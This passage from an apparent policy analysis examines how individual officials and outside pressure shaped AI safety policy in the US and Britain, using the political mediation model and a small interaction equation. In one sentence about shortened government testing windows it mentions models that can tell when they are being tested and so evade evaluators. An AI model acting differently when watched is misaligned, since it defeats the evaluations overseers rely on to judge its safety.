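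California shows the limits of focusing on champions. Newsom was not one, but he determined what became law by vetoing Wiener's first bill and signing the second a year later. Wiener mattered because he was still in the legislature to write the second bill.

Sacks's telephone call is an example of one person weakening a policy without stopping it. The order that Trump eventually signed was almost the same as before, except that it gave the government up to 30 days with a new model instead of 90 and added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, quotes Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, who thought that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". Sacks achieved more than that, because evaluators who have a third of the time will miss more, particularly in models that can tell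 when someone is testing them. But Mythos had given Trump's advisers a strong reason to act, and Sacks could not remove it.

These cases suggest that individuals had the most influence when they could act alone and no earlier policy existed. Sunak could found an institute without asking Parliament, whereas Kyle needed a slot in the legislative program and the support of colleagues who were worried about economic growth and relations with Washington. A champion's departure therefore weakens policy more while officials are still building an institution or policy than after it is running.

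### Outside pressure and sympathetic officials

The political mediation model, a theory from sociology, combines the roles of individuals and outside events. It holds that a campaign's effect depends on its political setting, including whether sympathetic officials hold power. Campaigners can get results just by organizing and holding limited protests when conditions are favorable, but must be more assertive when they are not, for example by trying to unseat their opponents. Amenta (2010), a review of research on movements and the state, adds that the structure of government also shapes how people organize.

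The main test concerns old-age pensions in the United States, where millions of people joined a movement in the 1930s to demand generous payments for the elderly. *Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky, 2005) examined state pension programs of the 1930s and 1940s and a 1939 Senate vote, controlling for other influences such as public opinion. In California, the movement's effect on policy varied with political conditions much as the model predicts. Petrow studied liberal movements as a group and also found that they influenced public opinion and voting in Congress, and that the relationship was stronger when there were more Democrats.

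A simple equation expresses the central idea. Let *M* be the amount of outside pressure, and let *S* be 1 if a sympathetic official holds the relevant power and 0 if not. Policy strength is then

*P* = *a* + *bM* + *cS* + *dMS*,

where *d* is positive because pressure achieves more when someone inside wants to use it. When the official leaves, *S* falls from 1 to 0 and policy loses *c* + *dM*. If *c* is 1 and *d* is 2, for instance, a departure costs 2 units when pressure is 0.5, but 7 units when pressure is 3.

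On this account, the departures of 2024 and early 2025 should have weakened policy little at first, because few voters or legislators were demanding action on AI catastrophe. They should have weakened it much more in 2026, when incidents and elections created pressure that nobody in the right office was ready to use. The American record fits reasonably well. Romney's bill had no chance of passing in 2025, so its disappearance changed nothing that year. By September 2026, senators were trying to draft the kind of blocking power that his bill had already set out in detail.

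Britain also fits the model. Most of the politicians who signed ControlAI's statement had no control over the government's legislative program, and ministers still did not introduce a bill. The model also explains the industry's success, since Musk and Zuckerberg were an outside group that found sympathetic officials in the White House.

The comparison with pensions is weak because elderly Americans stood to receive a monthly payment, which gave them a personal reason to join the movement and stay in it. Avoiding an AI catastrophe brings no such payment. Pressure that depends on news of the latest incident may fade before the officials who could use it take office.

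The next Congress will provide a better test. With Democratic majorities and the arrival of Wiener, the same level of public concern should be more likely to produce legislation than it was in 2025, although Trump can still veto it. If Congress passes a strong bill without another major incident, that would support the model. If bills stall until AI agents attack another company, incidents will look like the more important cause.
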